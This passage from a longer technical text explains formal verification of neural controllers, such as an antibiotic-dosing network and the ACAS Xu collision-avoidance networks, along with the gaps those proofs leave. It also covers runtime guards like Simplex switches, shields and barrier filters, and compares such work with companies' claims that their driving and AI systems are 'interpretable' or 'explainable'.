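The proof about a simulated drone in the previous section covered a neural controller. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) goes further in one respect, because its proof has no time limit. Its network chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. Every 12 hours, the network receives the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and outputs a dose. It has hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons, with about 9,000 adjustable numbers in total.

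The researchers avoided analysing the network over time. They first asked what any dosing rule f would have to satisfy at a single dose. If c is the concentration now, L is the safe limit and q is the most that one unit of the drug can raise the concentration, the condition is

c + q·f(c) ≤ L for every c from 0 to L.

Suppose the limit is 20, the concentration is 14 and q is 0.77. The rule may then give at most about 7.8 units. If each dose peaks before the next is given, the level of drug already in the blood is falling when a new dose arrives. The concentration therefore stays below the limit after this dose and, by the same argument, after every later one.

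A network verifier called Marabou checked the single-dose condition. Sirman and colleagues then used Rocq, a proof checker like Lean, to prove that the condition keeps the patient below the limit at all times. The Rocq proof assumes only that the network meets this condition, so it would apply equally to a small decision tree or a much larger network if either passed the same check. The researchers describe earlier work on aircraft collision avoidance that divided the problem similarly.

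The proof has a narrow scope. It models the body as a single container, and Rocq accepts Marabou's result without checking it, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate the whole proof. The training data came from simulated patients, and nobody evaluated whether the network doses well. A network that gave every patient a near-zero dose would also satisfy the safety condition. Still, the proof shows that engineers can prove an important property of a controller without understanding how it chooses its actions.

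### Proving first and making it readable later

Engineers can also start with a safe controller that nobody can read and then simplify it. Some programs compute a controller from a model of the system to be controlled and list the safe actions in each state. *dtControl 2.0* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2021) describes such a controller for a car that must never hit the car in front. Each line of its table is trivial to understand, but the table has 300,000 lines and fills 418 megabytes, so nobody could take in the whole of it.

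dtControl turns a controller's table of permitted actions into a decision tree. It keeps splitting until the tree gives a permitted action in every state of the table, so the original guarantee still holds. VIPER, by contrast, fits a tree to examples and may get some states wrong. dtControl can also drop some of the permitted actions to make the tree smaller. This never breaks a safety guarantee, but it can break a guarantee of reaching a goal. For example, if a robot may either wait or move forward in some state and the tree keeps only "wait", the robot never reaches its goal.

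The cruise-control table became three very different trees:

| Nodes | How Ashok and colleagues built it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 987 | Standard tree-building methods | Safe, but too large to explain |
| 3 | Dropping permitted actions | Safe, but only slows to the minimum speed |
| 11 | Tests based on the equations of motion | Safe, with the best performance |

The three-node tree is the easiest to read and the least useful. An expert had to supply the physics for the 11-node tree, because its tests combine speeds and distance in formulas that standard methods don't try. This tree was so clear that the researchers used it to find a bug in the original model of the cars. The proof could not have revealed that bug, because it assumed the model was correct.

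Other tables do not shrink as much. *dtControl* (2020), by Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, converted ten provably correct controllers into decision trees, and five of the trees had fewer than ten decision nodes. With the 2021 version, a controller for a truck with a trailer still needed 31,499 nodes.

### Four combinations

Real controllers exist in all four combinations of readable or not and proved or not.

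| | Proved safe for a stated property | Not proved safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Readable** | The five-node cart-pole tree of Schilling and colleagues, which keeps the pole within a set angle forever | The cart-pole tree of depth 3 from König and colleagues, which has a near-maximal score and known failures |
| **Not readable** | The dosing network of Sirman and colleagues, which keeps the drug below a limit for any number of doses | The toy Pong network that Bastani and colleagues copied, which has a perfect score and may or may not have failures |

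Readability therefore does not establish that a controller is safe. There is also no good evidence that readable controllers are safer on average. Such evidence would require comparing readable and unreadable controllers that score similarly on the same tasks, and checking them against the same specification. Jain and colleagues come closest to this comparison, but their trees were unreadable too.

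The evidence that trees are faster to verify is better, but most of it comes from small simulated plants with named inputs, and some of it is old. Bastani and colleagues compared verifying their tree with verifying a network using a 2017 tool, which predates alpha-beta-CROWN.

### When understanding shortens a proof

In all these cases, the solver used the controller's form, and nobody had to understand the controller. Research on how networks work internally links understanding to proof more directly. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to pick the largest number in a short list, then proved lower bounds on how often the networks were right.

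One can prove a limit on the network's error without understanding how it works, by running every possible list through it. There are about 17 million lists of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Someone who knows how the network finds the largest number can treat many lists as one case and prove a limit for all of them together. Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that more understanding gave shorter proofs. A wrong account of the mechanism gives a weak limit, so the strength of the limit also measures how faithful the account is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using the method to grade explanations that researchers have found by other means.

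The networks had a single layer and lacked parts that most transformers have. The main obstacle was small errors with no pattern that anyone could describe. A proof has to assume the worst case for each error, and these worst cases add up. In a controller, the errors would also pass through the plant and affect the next measurement.

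## What a proof leaves out, and guards that act at run time

A proof covers exactly what its specification states, within the model it uses. Some of the most studied networks in verification research, from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, show how much that can leave out. ACAS Xu tells an unmanned aircraft which way to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes too close.

### Correct advice and a collision

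ACAS Xu's designers first stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which they computed from a model of encounters. Aircraft computers have little memory, so researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate the table in less than 3 megabytes. Once a second, the system selects a network based on its previous advice and the time until the two aircraft reach the same height. The network receives the distance to the intruder, two angles and both speeds. It scores five options, and the system advises the one with the lowest score. The options are a weak or strong turn to either side and "clear of conflict", which means no turn.

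Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, used their solver of that name to check ten properties of these networks, including the following.

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | Proof for 41 networks, no answer in time for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | Proof for 1 network, counterexamples for 35 |
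| If the intruder is directly ahead, the network never chooses "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Proof for all 42 networks tested |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network chooses a strong right turn | Proof for the one network tested |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the network repeats it or chooses "clear of conflict" | Counterexample for the one network tested |

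Each property is about a single output of a single network. A network that alternated between strong left and strong right turns could satisfy the third property every second while the aircraft swung three degrees one way and three degrees back and flew on towards the intruder. To rule this out, a proof has to include the motion of both aircraft.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the whole control loop for the same networks. They made assumptions that favoured the system: perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice instantly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They defined a near mid-air collision as the two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally at the same height.

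Their program worked backwards from these collisions. It divided them into about 1.27 million small groups and calculated where the aircraft could have been one second before each group of collisions. It ran the networks to see which of those earlier positions would have produced the advice that led to the collision. It repeated these steps until no earlier positions remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active. To keep the number of cases finite, the program rounded positions, speeds and headings before passing them to a network.

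The program usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the collisions still happened when Bak and Tran replayed them without rounding. In one, the networks commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft was too slow to get clear. In another, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the networks turned it back into the path. A third collision followed a sudden switch from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. The switch came as the intruder's direction passed the point directly behind the aircraft, where the value of the angle jumps from −180 to 180 degrees.

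Some of these cases would have been hard to find by testing. Developers had earlier tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Bak and Tran ran batches of the same size under their own assumptions and found about 17 collisions per batch when both aircraft were at the same height. When the height difference was changing, they found an average of 0.07 per batch, or one collision in about 21 million encounters.

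One proof shows that a version of the system that rounds its inputs is safe for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof doesn't cover the original system, and it checks for collisions only once a second. Tests of the original system found a collision at 964 feet per second.

Later work has proved more, but the proofs are still partial. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) studied related networks that tell pilots to climb or descend. They started from a rule that earlier researchers had proved safe for all time, then checked whether the networks' advice always obeyed it. For intruders in level flight, the advice always obeyed the rule after two of the eight possible previous advisories. After the other six, they found unsafe advice and mapped all the regions where it occurred. In one case, the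 network told a climbing aircraft to descend, which led to a near-collision six seconds later. When the intruder was also climbing or descending, they found counterexamples for the first two advisories as well.

A readable controller would not necessarily have made the collisions easier to foresee. TCAS, the system that large airliners must carry today, consists of if-then rules that engineers can read. Yet Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) report in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that any change to those rules can have far-reaching, hard-to-predict effects on collision risk and the number of alerts. Even small changes need extensive analysis before approval. However, someone reading a rule might have noticed that it treated −180 and 180 degrees differently, although they are the same direction.

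### A specification that is wrong or incomplete

A proof can also be about the wrong requirement. The second property in the table failed for 35 networks, but Katz, Barrett and colleagues later judged these failures acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so they may keep an aircraft turning when the intruder is already far away.

Other researchers have treated the same behaviour as a fault. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) counts the inputs that break this property as unsafe and finds that they make up at least 2.35 percent of the cases it covers for one network. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) retrains 34 of the networks to remove the violations. The researchers accept the solver's results but disagree about whether users need the property, which is a matter of validation.

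In a readable controller, an engineer could easily spot a branch that repeated "weak left" because the last advice was "weak left", and could then ask whether the specification should allow it. Reading the controller helps less when the specification omits a requirement altogether. In the example of alternating turns, each turn is sensible on its own, so nothing in the rule would prompt a reader to add the missing requirement.

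### A plant that differs from its model

A proof about the closed loop also depends on the equations for the plant. The proof for the antibiotic-dosing network treats the body as a single container, although Sirman and colleagues note that more accurate models of the same drug use several. In the earlier example, with a limit of 20 and a concentration of 14, the proof allows a dose of 7.8 units because the model predicts a rise of at most 0.77 per unit. If each unit raises this patient's concentration by 0.9 instead, the dose takes it to 21, even though the network and the proof both work as intended.

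A model can also become outdated. TCAS's designers made assumptions about aircraft performance and traffic density that suited the 1990s, but both have changed since. Katz, Moss and colleagues write that, as a result, the system has tended to issue many unnecessary alerts, especially in busy airspace around airports.

The plant also includes people. TCAS calculates its advice on the assumption that pilots respond after five seconds. At a descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, a pilot who responds after nine seconds loses about 100 feet of the planned separation. Bak and Tran's analysis assumed no delay.

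In such cases the controller may be faultless, so reading it is unlikely to reveal the problem. But the 11-node cruise-control tree described earlier was clear enough for its makers to find a bug in their model of the cars. A reader who knows the plant well can sometimes recognise that a sensible-looking rule only makes sense for a plant different from the real one.

### Images that no specification describes

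A proof about braking can take the distance to the car in front as given. But if the controller receives only camera images, a full specification would have to define which combinations of pixels show a car and at what distance, and nobody knows how to write that definition.

Researchers often prove a much weaker property called local robustness, which means that small changes to a particular image do not change the network's answer. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) trained one network to recognise ten kinds of object in small photographs. The network was provably robust on only 44.7 percent of the test photographs, even though each colour value could change by at most 2/255 of its full range.

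Such a proof doesn't cover the next photograph, or the same scene in the rain. Even shifting the image by one pixel can turn a point on the edge between a dark coat and a white wall from nearly black to nearly white. That is far more than the permitted change, although the scene looks the same to a person.

As with the braking tree, a readable rule can help engineers work out how accurate its inputs must be, but not how often the image network gets those inputs wrong. In Motional's road tests, the planner reacted to a stopped vehicle that was not there. A proof that the planner always stops for stopped vehicles would still have held despite this error.

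### Arithmetic that differs from the proof

Most proofs treat a network's numbers as exact, but computers round them. In the common single-precision number format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0 because the format cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1. The same terms in the order 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 give the right answer, 1. A network adds up many thousands of terms, and different processors may add them in different orders.

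Jia and Rinard showed that rounding errors can invalidate a proof. They took 32 images from each of two collections and adjusted their brightness until a verifier could only just prove the network robust. They then searched the supposedly safe range around each image for one that the running program classified differently from the original. They tried five ways of running each network, making 320 cases, and found such an image in 82. The fastest method had the largest rounding errors and accounted for 32 of the 82. The networks were image classifiers and the researchers deliberately chose borderline cases, so the results don't measure how often the guarantee would fail in a controller.

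The difference can be much larger if someone has tampered with the network. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that behaved normally when computed exactly but differently on a particular kind of computer. None of the verifiers they tested gave correct limits for the network as it ran. They argue that verification must take the hardware and software into account.

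Checking the program's code directly would avoid the problem, but the tools are not ready. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight software verifiers on 912 examples of neural-network code. The verifiers often gave wrong results and could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that earlier editions of the field's annual competition accepted counterexamples that broke a property only if a small tolerance was allowed. In principle, the judges could have had to accept both one tool's proof of a property and another tool's refutation of it. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample counted against another tool's proof only if it satisfied the exact conditions on a fixed version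 of the software. Verdicts on borderline cases can still depend on how the computer rounds.

A safety margin helps if it is larger than any possible rounding error. When a is 1.1, the two-line controller keeps the state within 0.6 of zero, and the limit is 1, so an error of a millionth does not matter. But Jia and Rinard warn that a network can magnify small errors, so engineers need a proved bound on the error before they can rely on a margin. Bak and Tran avoided the problem by running the networks on each rounded input instead of reasoning about their formulas.

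Small decision trees are less exposed to rounding errors because each test compares one number with a threshold and involves little arithmetic. Their readability does not help people spot these errors, since the printed rule looks the same however the computer rounds.

### Guards: a trusted backup and a switch

Some of these gaps will remain when a system enters service, so engineers often add a runtime guard, which checks or overrides the controller's actions during operation. A guard can limit harm even if no one understands the controller. TCAS, an aircraft collision avoidance system, does this for pilots and air traffic controllers, acting independently of them in the last minute before a possible collision. Katz, Moss and colleagues cite simulations in which it cuts the risk of a mid-air collision about eightfold if one of the two aircraft carries it.

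In the Simplex arrangement, a learned controller normally runs the plant, with a simpler, trusted controller as a backup. A switch checks each action the learned controller proposes. If the action could put the plant in a state where the backup could not keep it safe, the switch uses the backup's action instead.

Suppose the plant multiplies the state x by 1.6 and adds the push, x must stay between −1 and 1, and the two-line controller is the backup. The backup can keep the plant safe forever from any state within 5/6, or about 0.833, of zero. The switch therefore accepts a push u only if

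|1.6x + u| ≤ 5/6.

At x = 0.5, the switch accepts the learned controller's proposal of no push, because the next state would be 0.8, which is safe. At x = 0.8, the same proposal would lead to 1.28, so the switch uses the backup's push of −0.5 instead, and the state becomes 0.78. The switch keeps the plant safe whatever the learned controller proposes.

The switch has to use the limit of 5/6, not the safety limit of 1. If it accepted any next state up to 1, it would let the controller apply no push at x = 0.6, since the next state would be 0.96. The backup would then take over too late, because its strongest push would still leave the state at 1.036.

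The backup braking system that stopped Motional's experimental car near a cyclist was a guard of this general kind, used on real roads. It worked before anyone understood what was wrong with the planner, but it also kept the safety driver from noticing the fault. These few encounters with one car show that a guard can prevent harm, but not how reliably it does so.

### Shields

A shield is a guard that a program computes from a specification and a model of the plant, so nobody has to design a backup by hand. König and colleagues note that it can act during training as well as in use. For a plant with a finite number of states, the usual calculation has three steps:

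1. Start with all the states that the specification calls safe.
2. Remove every state in which each available action might lead out of the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing more drops out.

In each remaining state, the shield permits only the actions that are certain to keep the plant in the set. The learned controller may choose any of them.

The same idea works for the plant above if pushes can range from −0.5 to 0.5. The set starts as every x within 1 of zero. A push can keep the next state within 1 only if x is within (1 + 0.5)/1.6, or 0.9375, of zero, so that becomes the new limit. The next round gives 0.898, and further rounds approach 5/6, the same limit as before.

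A shield for a large plant may need a lot of memory. The cruise-control table from the previous section, which is such a list of permitted actions, takes up 418 megabytes. Teuber and colleagues describe a more compact alternative, a formula derived from a proof. In their example of one car following another, the formula always permits full braking but allows other accelerations only if the gap and relative speed meet certain conditions. Engineers can have the car check the formula at every step as it drives, or try to prove in advance that the network always obeys it.

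A related guard corrects a network where it differs from a trusted table. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, ran simplified collision-avoidance networks on every point of a grid and stored the correct advice in a list wherever a network was wrong. In use, the system checks the list first and runs the network only if it finds nothing there. The network for horizontal turns was right at 99.65 percent of the points, and it and its list took up less than 5 MiB. The vertical network was right at 97.77 percent, but it and its list needed 223 MiB, nearly all of it for the list.

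The system's advice is guaranteed to match the table at every grid point, but the table's advice is not guaranteed to be safe. The guarantee also doesn't cover the effect of rounding a real state between grid points to the nearest one. The list is for a simplified horizontal system that fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second, so a list for the full system would be much larger.

### Barrier-function filters

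A Simplex switch replaces the whole action, even if a small correction would be enough. A barrier-function filter looks for the permitted action closest to the one the controller proposed. If the controller proposes π(s) in state s, the filter solves

minimise ‖u − π(s)‖²
subject to B(f(s, u)) ≥ (1 − γ)B(s) and u ∈ U.

Here f gives the next state, U is the set of actions the plant can carry out, and B is a barrier function that is at least zero in the region where the guard keeps the plant. The number γ (0 < γ ≤ 1) determines how quickly the plant may approach the edge of that region. If γ is 1, the plant may reach the edge in one step, and a smaller γ makes it slow down earlier.

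For the plant above, take B(x) = 0.64 − x², which protects the states within 0.8 of zero. At x = 0.7, suppose the controller proposes a push of +0.2, which would take the state to 1.32. With γ at 1, the next state may be at most 0.8, so the filter chooses −0.32, which gives 1.6 × 0.7 − 0.32 = 0.8. The two-line backup would have pushed by −0.5. With γ at 0.5, the next state may be at most about 0.752, so the filter chooses −0.368.

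In continuous time, many plants have equations of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, in which the action u enters linearly. The barrier condition then becomes

∇B(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αB(x),

where ∇B is the gradient of B and α, a positive number, plays a similar role to γ. This condition is linear in u. If the limits on the action are linear too, finding the nearest permitted action is a quadratic program, a standard type of problem that computers can often solve quickly enough to do so at every step.

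### What a guard needs and what it costs

The guard itself must be safe. For a filter, engineers need to prove that a permitted action exists in every state of the protected region, since otherwise the filter would have no solution in some states. For a Simplex switch, they need to prove that the backup keeps the plant safe from every state where it may have to take over. Li and colleagues show how a neural-network verifier can check barrier conditions for a stated plant model, so the tools that check controllers can also check guards. The guard must also receive accurate measurements and finish its calculation in time.

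The proof behind a guard has the same gaps as other proofs. If the real plant multiplies the state by 1.7 instead of 1.6, a state of 0.8 grows to 0.86, then 0.962, then 1.135, even if the guard applies its strongest push every time. Engineers intended the ACAS Xu prototype to guard against aircraft collisions, yet in one case it turned an aircraft back into the intruder's path.

Designing for a range of plants makes a guard more robust but limits what the controller can do. To allow for a multiplier of up to 1.7, the protected region would have to shrink from 0.833 to about 0.714, so the guard would forbid some actions that are safe on the expected plant. A cautious backup can also perform badly, like the three-node cruise-control tree that only slowed the car down. If a guard intervenes often, the plant may reach states that are rare in the learned controller's training data, where the controller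 is likely to propose worse actions. TCAS's caution leads to unnecessary alerts, which distract pilots and can make them trust its advice less.

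## How companies use these words

Several companies sell guards of this kind and describe them as transparent or interpretable. Others use the same words for a sentence that a driving model writes, a log of past decisions, a published document or a set of downloadable weights. A buyer who reads that a system is "explainable" therefore has to find out which part the company means. The company may also promise safety and, in the same paragraph, give evidence of something else.

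### Rules beside a learned planner

Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance systems, sells the best-known rule layer for cars, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Mobileye's *RSS Explained* (2019) calls its formulas and rules "transparent and verifiable". The rules operate separately from the learned part of the system, so this description does not apply to that part.

The first rule sets the minimum distance to the car in front:

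d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2c),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the car's own speed, w is the speed of the car in front, and ρ is the reaction time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the car accelerates at a until it reacts and then brakes at only b, while the car in front brakes at c. Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, ρ is half a second, and a, b and c are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The minimum distance is then about 40 metres. If the gap is any shorter, the car has to brake.

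Anyone can check this calculation, and engineers can prove that a car that keeps the calculated distance will stop in time if the stated assumptions hold. But if worn tyres limit the car's braking to 3 instead of 4, it needs about 59 metres and could hit the car in front if it keeps only the required 40.

Mobileye also claimed that, because the model can be proved correct, "testing is needed only to ensure implementation matches specification". This leaves out validation, because somebody still has to test whether the assumed braking figures hold on real roads and whether the sensors measure the gap correctly. Mobileye offered other evidence, including test driving in Jerusalem and adoption by the Chinese company Baidu, but gave no crash rates for those cars.

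Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) extends the claim from the rules to the whole system, saying that RSS and the company's road maps reduce variation "while keeping systems stable and interpretable". The rules can be easy to read while the networks that detect other cars remain opaque, so "interpretable" is accurate only for part of the product.

Ignite, a software venture of the German car-parts supplier FORVIA HELLA, applies the same idea to traffic law. FORVIA HELLA (2025) describes an engine that checks whether each planned manoeuvre is legal in the country where the car is driving, and alerts the control system if it is not. Ignite has since worked with Oxford Semantic Technologies, a Samsung-owned company whose program RDFox draws conclusions from facts and rules. In July 2026, *Explainable Knowledge-Based AI Could Unlock the Next Era of Autonomous Driving* (Larkin, 2026) described the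 result as "deterministic evidence explaining why an autonomous vehicle made every decision".

The evidence consists of "proof trees and decision logs", according to *Unlocking automated driving level 3 & 4 through explainable compliance* (Kortmann, 2026), the abstract of a conference talk by Ignite's technology chief. For example, if the planner proposes 95 kilometres per hour on a wet road where a sign limits cars to 80 in the wet, the proof tree would link the sign, the wet road and the proposed speed to the conclusion that the manoeuvre is illegal.

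Such a tree explains why the engine accepted or rejected the manoeuvre, but not why a learned planner proposed it. Many readers would understand "why the vehicle made the decision" to mean the latter. If a sensor wrongly reports a dry road, the tree will also reach the wrong answer without any error in its logic.

Felix Kortmann, the technology chief, told Computer Weekly that manufacturers could use this evidence to demonstrate "safe and compliant vehicle behaviour" for European type approval, the process that allows a vehicle model onto the market. The logs are direct evidence of compliance but much weaker evidence of safety, because a car can obey every traffic law and still hit a child who runs into the road. A test-track check by TÜV Rheinland, an independent testing company, would be stronger evidence of how the engine performs, but in June 2025 FORVIA HELLA described that check as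 a target. Tarre (May 2026) reported in *Ignite & Oxford launch AI tool for AV safety compliance* that the joint project centred on simulation software.

### Reasons in words

Wayve and NVIDIA use "explainability" to mean that a model gives reasons in sentences. When Wayve launched LINGO-1 in September 2023, it described the model as an essential first step towards explainability that would build public trust. Wayve also called LINGO-1 an "open-loop driving commentator", meaning it commented on driving but did not steer. The commentary could show what the model recognised in a scene, but it was weak evidence of how the car would act.

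Wayve partly addressed this in April 2024 with LINGO-2, which plans a path as well as commenting. In an announcement carried by Automotive World, the company said that tests in simulation and on public roads gave "a strong initial signal" of what aligning explanations with decisions could achieve. That wording is suitably modest, because alignment alone does not establish that the stated reason caused the action.

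In August 2026, NVIDIA made a stronger claim for Alpamayo, saying that the model's written reasons make driving decisions "inspectable and auditable for safety validation". NVIDIA's evidence includes benchmark scores for reasoning and driving. On a test of reasoning in unfamiliar scenes, the largest version, Alpamayo 2 Super, scored 0.433, while the general-purpose model GPT-5.5 scored 0.502. In 913 simulated driving scenarios, Alpamayo 2 Super scored 1.50, compared with 1.37 for the previous version, but the margins of error overlap.

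NVIDIA also reports 35 percent fewer close encounters in simulation for the first version. This result bears on safety and suggests that the model drives better, but a model can drive better even if its written reasons do not reliably record why it acted. The experiments on changing stated reasons, described above, showed only a weak link between the reasons and the planned paths in two earlier versions.

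NVIDIA describes its published Alpamayo models as teachers that run in data centres, and developers distil them into smaller models for the customer's car. A teacher's explanation could differ from how the smaller model reaches its decisions, just as the power-grid tree differed from the network it copied. If the smaller model generates its own explanations, the buyer needs tests of that model. NVIDIA expects the first production vehicles with distilled Alpamayo models around late 2026 or early 2027.

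NVIDIA has also made Alpamayo's weights available to download, and says developers can "own and audit" the model. Outsiders can't read a file of 34 billion numbers as they would a document, but they can use it to run experiments like those on the earlier versions. NVIDIA has kept private the roughly 115,000 hours of video it used to train the largest model, so a buyer cannot check how often trams or heavy snow, for example, appear in it. The company has published a separate collection of about 1,700 hours.

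### Explanations for a person who can intervene

Motional's claim for CW-Net is narrower and better supported. Tomov calls the explanations "causally faithful", and the planner's design, described earlier, supports this. Motional also tried the system on a test track and on public roads around Las Vegas, with an experienced safety operator in the driver's seat.

Tomov then uses the heading "Safer Without Compromise" for a passage about driving performance. Performance was nearly unchanged, which supports "without compromise" but not "safer". The evidence for "safer" is that people predicted the car's behaviour better and that one safety driver became more cautious near a cyclist. These effects matter when a person can take over. A passenger in a driverless taxi who reads that the planner has not detected a cyclist may be unable to do anything about it, although engineers could still use the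 display to find faults before the taxi goes into service.

### Driving records and safety cases

Waymo bases its main safety claim on how its cars have driven. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, December 2025) promises safety that is "proven, not just promised". As evidence, it cites well over 100 million miles without a human driver and a more than ten-fold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers. It does not offer the ability to explain each decision as a reason to trust the cars.

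This evidence directly addresses the claim, so it is more useful than a readable explanation to someone who wants to know how often the cars injure people. "Proven" is still too strong for deaths, because Waymo has driven too few miles to judge how often its cars kill people. The record also covers only Waymo's own cars in the cities where they drove, so another company with a similar design would need its own evidence.

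Waymo's main model passes information between its parts as long lists of numbers that nobody can interpret directly, but it also outputs objects, their properties and the layout of the road in readable form. Waymo says that these outputs allow a separate program in the car to check each planned path. They serve this purpose whether or not a person ever looks at them. Waymo's post gives no figures for how often the checker rejects a path or lets a dangerous one through.

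Waymo's *Safe to deploy* (2025) uses "safety transparency" in yet another sense, to mean publishing the twelve criteria that the company applies before it puts its driving system on the road. This is transparency in the ISO and IEC sense. Outsiders can use the criteria to judge whether Waymo asks the right questions before a release, but they would also need the results to judge whether a particular release passed. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, saw the December post as an attempt to build trust after several deadly incidents involving pets.

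Wayve also makes a safety claim that does not depend on commentary. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, its chief executive, Alex Kendall, said that the company could not just add data and hope that errors would disappear, and that it needed a functionally safe architecture and a "robust behavioral safety case". In February 2026, a funding announcement published by Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan described Wayve's "safety-by-design architecture". These phrases refer to the right kind of evidence, but a buyer would have to see the safety case to know whether it is convincing.

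### From 19 neurons to 40 billion parameters

Liquid AI, founded by four researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), shows how a claim about one network can become attached to much larger ones. In a 2020 AIhub article, Ramin Hasani, later the company's chief executive, said that researchers could identify the role of every cell in a driving network with 19 control neurons. He added that "this degree of interpretability is impossible for larger deep learning models". The claim covered only the control neurons, while the whole system, including the part that processed images, had 75,000 adjustable numbers.

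The researchers then put liquid networks on drones. Gordon (2023) wrote for MIT, in *Drones navigate unseen environments with liquid neural networks*, that the networks' parameters can change over time, "making them not only interpretable, but more resilient". The experiments tested whether drones could reach their targets in unfamiliar surroundings, such as a winter forest after training in summer. They supported the claim about resilience but did not test interpretability. A network whose parameters change as it runs is, if anything, harder to follow. Hasani said the tests used "controlled and straightforward scenarios" and that more work was needed before safe deployment.

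Liquid AI launched publicly in December 2023. Its *New generation of AI models from first principles* said the company's models build on a framework that "leads to causality, interpretability, and efficiency". Stephen Pagliuca, one of its investors, said the technology "allows for explainability as opposed to the black box of existing models". By then the claim was about general-purpose models for business rather than a network of 19 neurons.

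The first of these models, released in September 2024, had 1.3 billion, 3.1 billion and 40.3 billion parameters. The largest has more than 500,000 times as many parameters as the whole 2020 driving system. Liquid AI's *Liquid Foundation Models* described the architecture as "under control" and said the company could analyse it with signal-processing methods and probe its internal activity. The published results were scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and measurements of memory use. None measured whether a person could explain or predict an answer by inspecting the model.

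The evidence for the small network does not apply to language models. Much of it came from comparing individual neurons with a single output, the steering angle, and a language model has no comparable output. A language model is also too large to inspect in the same way. At one minute per number, a person could check the 1,069 numbers in the control part of the driving network in about 18 hours, but would need about 2,500 years for the smallest of the 2024 models.

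Size mattered even among small driving networks. In Farsang and colleagues' lane-keeping comparison, the sparse network of simpler neurons matched the road less closely with 64 neurons than with 19. Liquid AI could reasonably argue that Hasani's 2020 remark was about conventional networks, and that its own design is easier to analyse at any size. That may be true, but showing it would require new evidence from the large models.

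Liquid AI now says much less about interpretability. In late 2026, it calls itself "an efficiency-first foundation model company" and emphasises models that run quickly and privately on phones, laptops and cars. Its list of workplace values, which concern how employees document their work, includes a preference for mechanisms "whose behavior can be inspected over black-box shortcuts". Outsiders can at least study its current models, because their weights can be downloaded, unlike those of its 2024 models.

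Liquid AI still presents the early driving work as part of its history. Its *Introducing Liquid Labs* says that research on liquid networks "became the basis" for its foundation models. In McKinsey's *The case for liquid foundation models*, Hasani recalls driving a car with "a handful of neurons" and later promises businesses "a lot more control, certainty, and reliability". A reader could easily assume that the driving result supports the promise. Liquid AI also has an April 2026 agreement with Mercedes-Benz, but it covers speech and language inside the car, not driving.

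### Why companies offer explanations

Companies have good reasons to provide explanations, even if these don't prove safety. Fortune's *Microsoft-backed self-driving car startup Wayve might finally have an answer* (2023) reported a surge in demand for trust and transparency after delays and problems with existing driverless services. Kendall told the magazine that language was a powerful way to make a driving system "safe, understandable, [and] relatable". A passenger whose car stops on an empty road wants to know why, and a short answer may keep them from becoming alarmed or getting out when it is dangerous.

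Regulators also ask for transparency, and Tomov expects that technology like CW-Net could become a requirement as they request more of it. Kortmann argues that proving legal compliance is a bigger obstacle to selling automated cars worldwide than general driving performance. A manufacturer that has to satisfy authorities in several countries therefore has good reason to pay for a tool that connects each manoeuvre to the relevant law.

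Records are also useful after a crash. Suppose a car with a rule engine turns left across the path of a motorcycle. If the log shows that the engine's inputs did not include the motorcycle, investigators would look at the sensors and the image network. If the inputs did include it and the engine still permitted the turn, they would look at the rules. The answer could decide which supplier has to pay. NVIDIA similarly suggests using Alpamayo's reasons to find out whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or action. That requires the reasons to be faithful, whereas a log of the engine's inputs only has to be complete.

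Some companies have also argued for clearer language. Mobileye's *When it comes to AV safety, experience counts* says that every company calls safety its most important consideration, and argues that "we must be more transparent about the meaning of this statement".

### Advertising law

No special advertising rule defines "interpretable" or "explainable", so general law applies. In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices, including those aimed at business customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires companies to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim, whether stated or implied, before they make it. A company that advertises a particular level of proof must have that level.

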